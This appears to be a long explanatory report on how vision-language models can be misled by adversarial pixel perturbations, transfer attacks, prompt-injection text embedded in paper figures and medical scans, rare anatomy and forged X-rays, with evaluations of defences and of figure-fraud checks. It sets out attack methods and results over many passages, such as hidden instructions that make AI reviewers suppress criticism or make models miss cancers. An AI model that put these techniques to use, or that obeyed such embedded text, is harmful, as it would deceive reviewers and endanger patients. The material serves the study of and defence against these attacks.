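Turning a chart into a table protects a model from a deceptive axis only if the model copies the right numbers. Someone who can edit the image file may be able to make the model copy the wrong ones with an adversarial perturbation, a computed set of tiny changes to pixel values that leaves the chart looking the same to a person. Researchers have tested such perturbations mostly on photographs, and much less often on scientific figures and documents.

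### Why tiny shifts add up

An image file stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), a square image 577 pixels on a side is a list of about a million such values. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each value x by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker wants to raise the score but may shift each value by no more than a small limit, ε. If δ is the list of shifts, the attacker's problem is to

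maximise score(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The best solution is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each shift then adds ε times the size of the weight. With a million values, an average weight of 0.001 (ignoring signs) and a limit of 0.01, the score moves by

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

Each shift contributes only 0.00001. Most people wouldn't notice a change of 0.01, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

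Random noise of the same size barely changes this model's score, because about half the shifts raise the score and the other half lower it. If the weights are all equally large, the typical net change is 0.001 × 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 0.01. The attack's effect is a thousand times larger because all its shifts move the score in the same direction. A good test of an attack therefore compares it with random noise of the same size.

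When the changes to an image are small enough, a vision-language model behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. The gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel value affects the output, serves as the weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate the gradient from the model's parameters, adjust the image slightly, and repeat, reducing any change that exceeds the limit.

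### Disrupting a description is easier than choosing one

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the encoder, which turns pixels into vectors. The encoder had 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. On one of these models, attacking through the encoder took about 100 seconds per image, while attacking through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

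The researchers used 1,000 photographs and tried two goals. The first was to make the model's description stop matching the photograph, and the second was to make it match another photograph, picked at random. These are the success rates with a limit of 0.05 per value:

| Model | Description no longer matches | Description matches the other photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
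| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The first column may be somewhat inflated. Zini and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether two one-sentence descriptions differed in meaning, but didn't check how often it reported a difference when only random noise had been added to the photograph. The gap between the columns is still very large. Quadrupling the limit to 0.20 raised Qwen's figure in the second column to 25% but left Phi's at about 2%.

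An attacker could therefore probably stop a model from reading the drug chart more easily than they could make it report a recovery rate of 60%, though a dishonest author would usually want it to report the 60%.

### Models the attacker can't inspect

Against a commercial model, an attacker has to compute the perturbation on open models and hope that it transfers. A common method starts with a target image and changes the source image until several open encoders represent the two in similar ways. If E₁ to Eₘ are the encoders, the attacker tries to

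maximise the average of similarity(Eₖ(x + δ), Eₖ(target)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A perturbation crafted against several encoders is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them, so it is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model.

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three recent commercial models. They mainly added a small network that learned from thousands of image pairs to suggest a good starting perturbation. Perturbations were limited to 16/255, or 16 brightness steps. An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered photograph and the target at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

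| Photographs | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, categories used in training the network | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, new categories | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| ObjectNet, a different collection | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% |

The models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and the results might differ if they had longer to think.

An attack's success depends heavily on the limit. On six open models, one of the attacks that Shahgir and colleagues tested succeeded 61.6% of the time with a limit of 16 steps and 22.5% with a limit of 8. Halving the limit cut the success rate by more than half, whereas in the linear example it would only halve the effect. This may be because a model's description changes only when the effect is large enough to switch it from one answer to another.

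The definition of success matters as well. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, attacked three commercial models with 100 pairs of photographs, varying both the limit and the similarity rating that an attack needed:

| Limit per value | Required similarity | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
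| 8 steps | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 steps | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16 steps | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16 steps | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

The method first covers parts of the photograph to find the regions that most affect a model's description, then concentrates the pixel changes there. This took 121 questions per image to the model under attack. Asking an open model instead worked almost as well, with success rates of 93%, 81% and 64% at 16 steps and a required similarity of 0.3.

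Two earlier attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9% and 20% of the time, but this method succeeded 70% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most vulnerable of the three models that Shahgir and colleagues tested. These results show that resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to another, but not that Claude models have become weaker, because the studies used different models, photographs and attacks. Newer models have sometimes done better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models.

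### One altered image, many questions

A perturbation that changes a model's answer to one question about a figure may not change its answers to others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, developed an attack that doesn't require knowing which questions users will ask. It targets the network that passes information from the encoder to the language model. Using random questions unrelated to the image, the attack perturbs the image so that this network's output differs as much as possible from its output for the original. The language model then receives damaged information whatever the user asks.

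They tested an older open model, InstructBLIP, on 32 photographs with 50 questions each and a limit of 8 brightness steps:

| Part attacked | Questions used to compute the attack | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 78.0 |
| Whole model | The 50 test questions | 42.4 |
| Whole model | 25 unrelated questions | 54.5 |
| Connecting network | 1 unrelated question | 45.7 |
| Connecting network | 25 unrelated questions | 44.1 |

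An attacker who knew the questions in advance did almost no better than QAVA. Using 25 unrelated questions, QAVA lowered the score on yes-or-no questions from 94 to 73, on questions about numbers from 70 to 47, and on all other questions from 67 to 20. QAVA makes wrong answers more common but doesn't let the attacker choose them.

### Altered figures in peer review

The most relevant test for scientific figures is PaperGuard, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026. It contains 1,136 papers, 605 from the machine-learning conference ICLR and 531 from the publisher F1000Research. Perturbations take a lot of computation, so the researchers tested altered figures on a random sample of 120 papers.

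An AI reviewer gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality, soundness and clarity. It reviewed the paper once with its original figures and once with an altered figure, while the text stayed the same. The researchers computed the alterations in three ways. PGD and Auto-PGD follow the gradient within a limit on each pixel value, and Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest overall change that works. The table shows the average increase in the sum of the eight scores:

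| Model | PGD | Auto-PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 12.8 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.6 | 14.0 | 9.2 |

An increase of 9 to 14 points in the sum averages 1.1 to 1.8 points per score. That could matter for a borderline paper, but the benchmark doesn't measure acceptance decisions. Zhao and colleagues chose papers that reviewers had rejected or leaned towards rejecting, so the scores may have had more room to rise than those of a typical submission.

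A bigger problem is that the perturbations weren't compared with random noise, and the limit per pixel isn't given as a number. Under the reviewing prompt, the model had to cap a score at 7 if it found a notable weakness and deduct a point for each further one. A model that can't make out a figure might find fewer weaknesses in it and give higher scores, even if the perturbation wasn't designed to raise them.

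The transfer results make this possibility harder to dismiss. Figures altered with PGD using one of the three small models raised another small model's total by 9.8 to 12.5 points, and figures altered with Carlini–Wagner raised it by 6.3 to 8.1. On three larger open models, the increases were 7.4 to 8.9 points with PGD and 5.0 to 6.1 with Carlini–Wagner. Figures altered using LLaVA raised Janus's total by 12.5 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from figures altered using Janus itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the perturbations exploit visual features that the models share. But the same pattern would appear if almost any disturbance of the figures raised the scores. A test with random noise would help to tell the two explanations apart.

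Ordinary processing of the images weakened the attacks but didn't stop them. After resizing and JPEG compression, the average increase from projected gradient descent (PGD) fell from 12.2 points to 8.9. The researchers didn't test the altered figures on any commercial model.

### Instructions for the model

An embedded instruction, text that the model reads as a command, can also raise a paper's scores. Unlike a perturbation, it is readable and takes no calculation to create. If it is inside a figure, it must stay legible after the service shrinks the image, so very small print would probably have no effect.

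Zhao and colleagues tested commercial models with instructions at the beginning or end of the paper's text. They counted an attack as successful if the overall score rose by at least one point. The last column gives the average change in the sum of all eight scores:

| Model | Successful attacks | Increase in the sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 6.7 |
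| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 9.4 |

These increases come from instructions in text, so they don't measure how well an instruction inside a figure would work. The instructions mostly suppressed criticism. On average, Claude's reviews contained 2.6 fewer negative comments and 1.1 more positive ones.

Stronger models were often easier to manipulate, apparently because they follow instructions better. A small DeepSeek model was the least affected, at 46%, but it produced a usable review only about 62% of the time.

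Warning the reviewer about hidden instructions barely helped. Across three models, the warning lowered the attacks' success rate by at most five percentage points, and it lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points, which would penalise honest authors.

### Training models to resist

A developer can train an encoder on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. At each step, the training program computes a damaging perturbation for the current version of the encoder, then adjusts the encoder to resist it. The aim is to

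minimise the average, over training images, of the largest error that any allowed δ can cause

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes an attack. It can also make the model worse on ordinary images. Zini and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and resistance to perturbations.

Training on random noise is cheaper. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, tried it on the encoders of three open models and measured how well each model handled a range of ordinary visual tasks:

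| Model | Before: clean images | Before: noisy images | After: clean images | After: noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 26.9 | 27.3 |

After training, noise lowered the first two models' scores by fewer points, but both still scored lower on noisy images than they had before training. The training also taught the models to avoid harmful answers, which may explain some of this decline. It made toxic responses less common in all three models, on both clean and noisy images.

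The noise in this test was much stronger than the perturbations in most of the attacks above, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. But the test shows that random noise can change a model's answers, which is another reason to include such noise as a comparison.

### Cleaning or redrawing the image

A service can instead try to remove the perturbation before the model sees the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several simple filters on 50 altered photographs, with GPT-5 as the target:

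| Processing | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality settings | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 94–96% |
| Adding random noise | 68% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 56% |

Many document systems already compress and resize images, but these steps gave almost no protection here. Smoothing helped, but more than half the attacks still succeeded with the best filter. Smoothing would also damage an unaltered chart. A filter that averages every pixel with its immediate neighbours would make a black line one pixel thick only a third as dark. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't measure how much the filters reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

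A diffusion model, the kind of AI model that many image generators use, can remove the perturbation more thoroughly. It adds noise that masks the perturbation, then reconstructs a cleaner picture. Wang, Zuo and colleagues combine this with their noise-trained models, because the reconstruction tends to leave some random-looking noise. This process can compromise the image as evidence, because the diffusion model fills in what looks plausible. It might change a digit in a chart or remove a faint lesion from a scan.

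A journal could avoid the problem by discarding the submitted image and drawing the chart itself from the authors' data file. Redrawing the chart from a table that a model extracted from the image might not help, because the perturbation could corrupt the table. Authors would also have to share their data, and the method doesn't work for photographs or scans.

### Searching for known attacks

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing each paper with a collection of known attacks. Their system splits the text into short passages, converts each passage and each figure into a vector, and retrieves those closest to a known attack. A language model then checks whether each retrieved passage or figure contains an instruction to the reviewer or only discusses such attacks.

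This worked well on text. In the main test, the system caught 93% of the attacked papers and flagged no clean ones. It also found the hidden instructions in all 17 real papers that the researchers checked, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found them in 11. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to look different from known ones, the system still caught all of them but flagged 5% of clean papers.

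For figures, the system caught 90% of the attacks. Zhao and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 0.10 and call it near zero, but they write 100% as 1.00 in the same results, so 0.10 apparently means 10%. If 10 of 1,000 submitted papers contained an altered figure, a system with these rates would catch 9 of them and also flag 99 clean papers, so only one in twelve flagged papers would contain an altered figure.

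The method is also better suited to instructions than to perturbations, because its final check is for an instruction in the figure and a perturbation contains none. An attacker can also compute a new perturbation for every image, so a collection of old ones may be of little use against a new attack method.

### Attackers who know the defence

The filter results above come from perturbations computed without considering the filters. A real attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the calculation to look for changes that still work after filtering.

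In the linear example, suppose the million weights are all 0.001 in size but randomly positive or negative, and a filter replaces each group of four pixel values with their average. The original perturbation raised the score by 10 without the filter, but now raises it by only about 2.5 because many of the shifts within each group cancel out. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead shift all four values in a group in whichever direction raises the score, for a total increase of about 3.75. Testing the filter with only the original perturbation would therefore make it look stronger than it is.

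A filter that makes the gradient hard to calculate can mislead a tester even more, because an attack that follows the gradient may fail even though another method would find a damaging perturbation. Zhao and colleagues used three attack methods partly for this reason. They also tested the search system against rewritten instructions, which was a step towards testing an informed attacker, but those tests covered only text.

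In peer review, authors have a motive and an opportunity to adapt to AI reviewers. In their survey of AI in scientific publishing, Wang and colleagues warn that fixed tests can overestimate the reliability of AI reviewers once authors can query them and adjust their papers. There is much less direct evidence of how authors have responded to the defences conferences have introduced.

### Changing a value in a chart

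None of these experiments shows a perturbation making a model read 54% as 60% from a bar chart. In the photograph tests, an attack succeeds if the model's description resembles the target image, but two descriptions of the drug chart could be almost identical and still differ in the one number that matters. PaperGuard uses scientific figures but measures review scores, so it doesn't show whether the models misread any values.

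The closest evidence comes from *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which altered scanned invoices so that a model would give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a question about the invoice. Some tests changed the whole page, and others only a small area, such as a logo or stamp. The attacks worked on two small document-reading models, Pix2Struct and Donut. A false total on an invoice is similar to a false value in a chart, and an AI agent that acted on the false total could pay the wrong amount.

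The attackers, however, had the models' parameters and knew exactly how the system would process the image and what the question would be. Pintore and colleagues also tried to make the models answer every question about a document wrongly, but the effect didn't seem to carry over to questions they hadn't used to calculate the pixel changes. QAVA did produce wrong answers to such questions on photographs, by attacking the connecting network. Pintore and colleagues left attacks on models with secret parameters to future work.

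Ordinary damage to a chart can also affect the values a model reports. Shin and colleagues found that models invented values, misread trends and confused labels more often on noisy and partly covered charts, though the damage was not designed to cause a particular error.

Charts may also be harder to attack than photographs. A white pixel is already at full brightness, so an attacker can only darken it. If the image in the linear example were entirely white and half the weights were positive, half the useful shifts would be impossible and the score would move by 5 rather than 10. Perturbations are also probably easier to see on a plain white background. But changing one reading from a chart is a smaller change than making a model mistake the chart for a different scene, so it might need a smaller perturbation.

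## How can AI readers of medical scans be misled?

Someone could alter a medical scan without touching the scanner or the model, because the scan passes through several systems before the model reads it. A hospital archive stores the image, and other software may send it to a model on another company's servers. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that many scans also reach hospitals from outside clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc. A malicious browser extension could also change what a doctor sends to the model.

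The most obvious motive is money. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if an image classifier calls it melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first submit a photo of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking that photos came from the right patient, the clinic could perturb the genuine one. The researchers demonstrated this by changing a classifier's verdict on a harmless mole from benign, with over 99% confidence, to malignant, with 100% confidence. The paper also suggests that a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment if a regulator let an algorithm measure the results of a trial.

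Some manipulation would be hard to call fraud. Rotating an image slightly can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist can hold a camera at any angle. A clinic could also take many images of a patient and send only the most favourable one.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software to approve claims. He also thought hackers were unlikely to use such attacks to hurt patients, because people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it. These judgements predate today's vision-language models.

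### Changes outside the diseased area

Attacks designed for photographs often leave visible marks on a grey scan. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by changing only patches of the background, by up to 16 brightness steps, and leaving the diagnostically important part of the image untouched. Their program computes the changes on four open encoders to try to steer a model towards a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

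The researchers used 1,000 medical images and tested six models without access to the internal parameters of the commercial ones. An older GPT model compared each model's findings before and after the alteration and scored the difference from 0 to 1. Plausible changes in the diagnosis scored high, while an answer that mistook an X-ray for an MRI scan scored low. The table compares the new attack with the best of five earlier ones:

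| Image | GPT-5, best earlier attack | GPT-5, new attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best earlier attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Skin | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Mammogram | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| MRI | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ultrasound | – | – | 0.40 | 0.52 |

This paragraph omits the GPT-5 ultrasound scores because the paper labels them "predicted", so they may not be measurements. InternVL, an open model, was easier to mislead, with scores from 0.73 to 0.87.

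These scores are not success rates, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the X-rays got a wrong diagnosis. The judge compared each answer with the model's own earlier answer, which could also have been wrong.

It is also unclear how much of each score comes from the attack, because a model may describe the same scan differently each time. In a separate experiment, Gemini's score was 0.33 with a limit of 4 brightness steps, 0.34 with 8 and 0.48 with 16. The score barely changed between 4 and 8, as one would expect if the judge gave about 0.3 to any two answers about the same scan. But one of the earlier attacks scored only about 0.16 on Gemini, which is evidence against a minimum that high, unless the judge marked the attack down for changing the type of scan. Scoring two answers about the same unaltered scan would help settle this.

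Three medical interns also rated 30 altered images of each type. They scored image quality at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the scan is still readable and 5 means it looks identical to the original. The alterations were not invisible, but they were less obvious than those of two earlier attacks, which scored 3.1 and 1.5. In one serious example, altering the scan changed a model's answer from a possible brain tumour to normal.

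In a smaller test that counted wrong diagnoses directly, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, perturbed 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to classify them. The X-rays were divided equally between normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacities. GPT-4.1 got 61% wrong, while random guessing would get 75% wrong. The case study doesn't report how many of the unaltered X-rays it misclassified, and that number could be large because COVID-19 is hard to tell from other lung opacities. In one case, the model changed its diagnosis from lung opacity to COVID-19 and described findings to match. It gave its confidence as high both times, so the confidence rating would not have warned a doctor.

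### Text in the image

Clusmann and colleagues tested embedded instructions on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers: CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, skin photographs, views from an endoscope and slides of tissue. They added text telling the model to report that the organ was healthy, either in the image itself, in the image before it or in the typed request. The table shows how often each model then missed the cancer:

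| Model | Missed without the text | Missed with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of the cancers when the added text was bold and 14% when it was faint. The 14% is lower than its miss rate with no added text, which suggests that chance has a large effect on results from 18 patients.

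Two defences mostly failed. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content didn't significantly help. Telling the model to behave ethically lowered the attack's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but it didn't protect the other three models. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Every patient in that study had cancer, so it couldn't show whether added text makes a model report disease in a healthy person. A later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested whether text could make models report things that were absent as well as miss things that were present. Four models answered questions about 100 clips, such as whether a polyp or a surgical needle was visible. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5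 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and that of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, fell from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly at the start or end lowered Gemini's accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

On ten clips that showed bleeding, a false message that there was none lowered Gemini's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten clips without bleeding, the opposite message lowered it from 90% to 67%. A false message made to look like information from the surgical equipment barely affected Gemini but misled o4-mini as much as an obvious overlay did.

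The researchers also had the models describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. The models also got these details wrong more often when the false message was on the screen. A supervisor who used these descriptions to check a model's conclusion would therefore be relying on evidence that the same text had distorted.

A hospital can't simply tell its model to ignore all text in scans, because they often include useful labels, such as measurements or a letter marking the left or right side of the body.

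### Rare anatomy

A scan can mislead a model even when nobody has altered it. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the bottom. A few people have extra fingers, and about one in 10,000 has organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of such anatomy and matched them with 100 typical ones. They asked 25 models simple questions, such as how many kidneys a scan shows, and gave three medical students the same test. The last column shows how often each reader gave the answer for typical anatomy when the image showed something else:

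| Reader | Correct, typical anatomy | Correct, rare anatomy | Typical answer to a rare image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| MedGemma 4B, a medical model | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |

The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the typical images but was among the weaker models on the rare ones, so a high score on ordinary scans is poor evidence that a model will detect unusual anatomy.

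The errors resemble those on the five-legged dogs described earlier, where models gave the familiar number instead of counting. When the kidneys were fused into one, known as a horseshoe kidney, the models reported two kidneys in 96% of cases. Among 10,000 people having abdominal scans, about 20 would have a horseshoe kidney, and a model with that error rate would get about 19 of them wrong. A surgeon who planned an operation from its report could be unprepared for the fused kidney.

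The remedies the researchers tried did little. The largest version of Qwen3-VL has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it got 25.9% of the rare images right, compared with 25.0% for the smallest. More reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the models that the anatomy might be rare raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of those tested, but still left a large gap. Leading models that were allowed to answer "Unsure" did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

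### Answers without a scan

Asadi and colleagues, who found that models describe images they never received, also examined what those descriptions contained. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including brain scans, chest X-rays and skin photographs, without attaching any. They repeated each request 200 times. Normal results and refusals were among the most common individual outcomes, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could cause an urgent false alarm as well as false reassurance.

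Removing the images from a medical test shows how much of a model's score depends on them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with multiple-choice questions based on two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* reports a similar test on the Japanese board examination for radiologists:

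| Test and model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA questions, GPT-5 | 87% | 83% |
| NEJM questions, GPT-5 | 81% | 68% |
| Japanese radiology examination, o3 | 72% | 67% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image, GPT-5 | 66% | 38% |

A model can score well without seeing the images because a patient's symptoms often point to the diagnosis. This isn't always a fault, since doctors use symptoms too. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an older test in which GPT-4V's first diagnosis was right for 8.3% of images shown alone and 29.1% of those shown with the clinical context. But if a model can answer most of a test's questions correctly without the images, the test is a poor measure of how well it reads them.

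The last row of the table is more troubling. Clinicians had agreed that those 175 questions couldn't be answered from the text, but GPT-5 without the images still scored above the rate for guessing, about 20%. It apparently recognised patterns in the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones, its score without images fell to 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same questions because it often refused to answer without the image. The test counted those refusals as failures, although refusing is the right response to a missing scan.

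In another experiment, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. A model that based its answers on the images should have lost less accuracy, although some of the new images may have been harder to diagnose.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method for training models to refuse to answer when they lack the right image. Before training, ten open models answered 45% to 88% of questions asked without the right image. After training, they answered 3% to 18%. The models no longer invented findings for blank images. The remaining errors came from real images of the right kind that weren't the ones in question, as could happen if a hospital mixed up two patients' chest X-rays. The trained models also refused to answer about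 some valid images.

### Forged scans

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues introduced CT-GAN, a deep-learning method for tampering with three-dimensional scans. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite it to support their warning that attackers could reach scans through a compromised scanner, the hospital's image archive or cloud storage.

AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists* reports that Zhou and colleagues used a generative network to make mammograms with cancer look healthy and healthy ones look cancerous. A diagnostic model classified 42 of the 44 altered cancer images (95%) as healthy and 209 of the 319 altered healthy images (66%) as cancerous. Hiding a cancer worked more often than inventing one, and it could be more dangerous, because a false positive usually leads to more tests. Five radiologists tried to tell the fake mammograms from real ones, and their accuracy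 ranged from 29% to 71%.

Making a convincing fake no longer takes a specialised program. For *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Radiology, March 2026), Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues generated 77 X-rays of various parts of the body with GPT-4o and mixed them with 77 real ones. Seventeen radiologists from six countries first diagnosed the X-rays and rated their quality without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked if they had noticed anything unusual, seven said that some of the images were AI-generated. Neuroscience News reprints the paper's abstract in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

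JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake X-rays. Ordinary diagnostic work therefore gave them little reason to suspect the fakes.

The researchers then told the radiologists that some of the images were fake and asked them to pick those out. The AI models did the same task:

| Reader | Accuracy at telling fake from real |
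|---|---|
| Radiologists, average | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |

GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had made the fake X-rays, but it still missed some. Gemini did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Individual radiologists ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher. Specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists, but years of experience made no difference. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from a specialised generator called RoentGen, the radiologists averaged 70%.

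The fake X-rays tended to look too perfect, with smooth bones, very straight spines and unusually clean fractures. A radiologist who knows these signs may do better, at least until the generators improve. But half of the X-rays in the study were fake, and the share in a hospital would presumably be tiny. If one X-ray in 1,000 were forged, a radiologist who correctly judged 75% of both real and fake X-rays would flag about 330 real ones for every forgery they caught.

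### What a doctor would catch

A doctor who only reads the model's report is unlikely to notice any of these problems. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check highly critical decisions, but how much this helps depends on what went wrong and on whether the doctor looks at the scan before accepting the model's answer.

Failures without an attacker are probably the most common, since they require no motive or skill. They are also the easiest for a person to catch. The medical students recognised most of the rare anatomy, and anyone who opens the patient's file can see that a scan is missing.

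A perturbation is useful only when somebody may inspect the image but the model's answer decides the outcome, as with the insurer and the mole. If a doctor reads the scan independently, the disease is still visible and the attack may achieve nothing. If nobody looks at the scan, an attacker could simply substitute another patient's. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, predicted that insurers would start to require an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before paying. Borderline cases would suit a fraudster best, because doctors may disagree about them and a reviewer couldn't easily show that the model was wrong.

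Text embedded in a scan is a more realistic threat than attacks that require knowledge of the model, because the attacker only needs access to the image. A doctor who looks at the scan could notice large text, and would probably see a tumour even if they missed the text. The risk is greater where a model sorts scans by urgency before any doctor sees them, because a scan wrongly marked as healthy could wait at the back of the queue.

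The X-ray study suggests that forgery is the hardest deception to catch by eye. The simplest forgery is a genuine scan of someone else, which has no unnaturally smooth bones or straight spine to give it away. A doctor has a better chance of catching it by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones, checking it against the symptoms or scanning the patient again. Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each scan when the machine takes it, which would expose later changes to the file but not a scan of the wrong person.

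## How do journals and investigators find reused or altered figures?

Journals and independent investigators check biomedical papers by comparing images to find ones that match when they shouldn't. An AI reviewer that receives only one paper can't do all of this, because it usually can't know that a photograph of cells appeared elsewhere under a different label.

Many of the suspect pictures are western blots. To make one, a researcher separates the proteins in several samples on a gel, transfers them to a membrane and makes one protein visible. Each sample occupies a vertical lane, and a darker band means more of the protein. Four problems are common in blots and microscope photographs:

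| Problem | What the figure contains | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated panel | One picture stands for two different experiments | Somebody inserted the same file twice |
| Overlap or rotation | Two pictures show the same specimen, one of them shifted, turned or mirrored | Somebody mislabelled a photograph |
| Splicing | Lanes from different places or different gels stand side by side like neighbours | Somebody cut out irrelevant lanes and forgot to say so |
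| Cloning | A band or a group of cells appears twice within one image | Hard to explain as an accident |

### Permitted changes, carelessness and intent

Elsevier's guidance for editors, *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*, lets authors adjust brightness, contrast and colour balance as long as the changes don't hide anything in the original. Authors may not enhance, move, remove or add a specific feature. The publisher Brieflands' policy, *Image Manipulations* (2024), requires any such adjustment to apply to every pixel, so an author may darken a whole blot but not just one faint band. It also accepts spliced blots if dividing lines mark the joins and the caption explains them.

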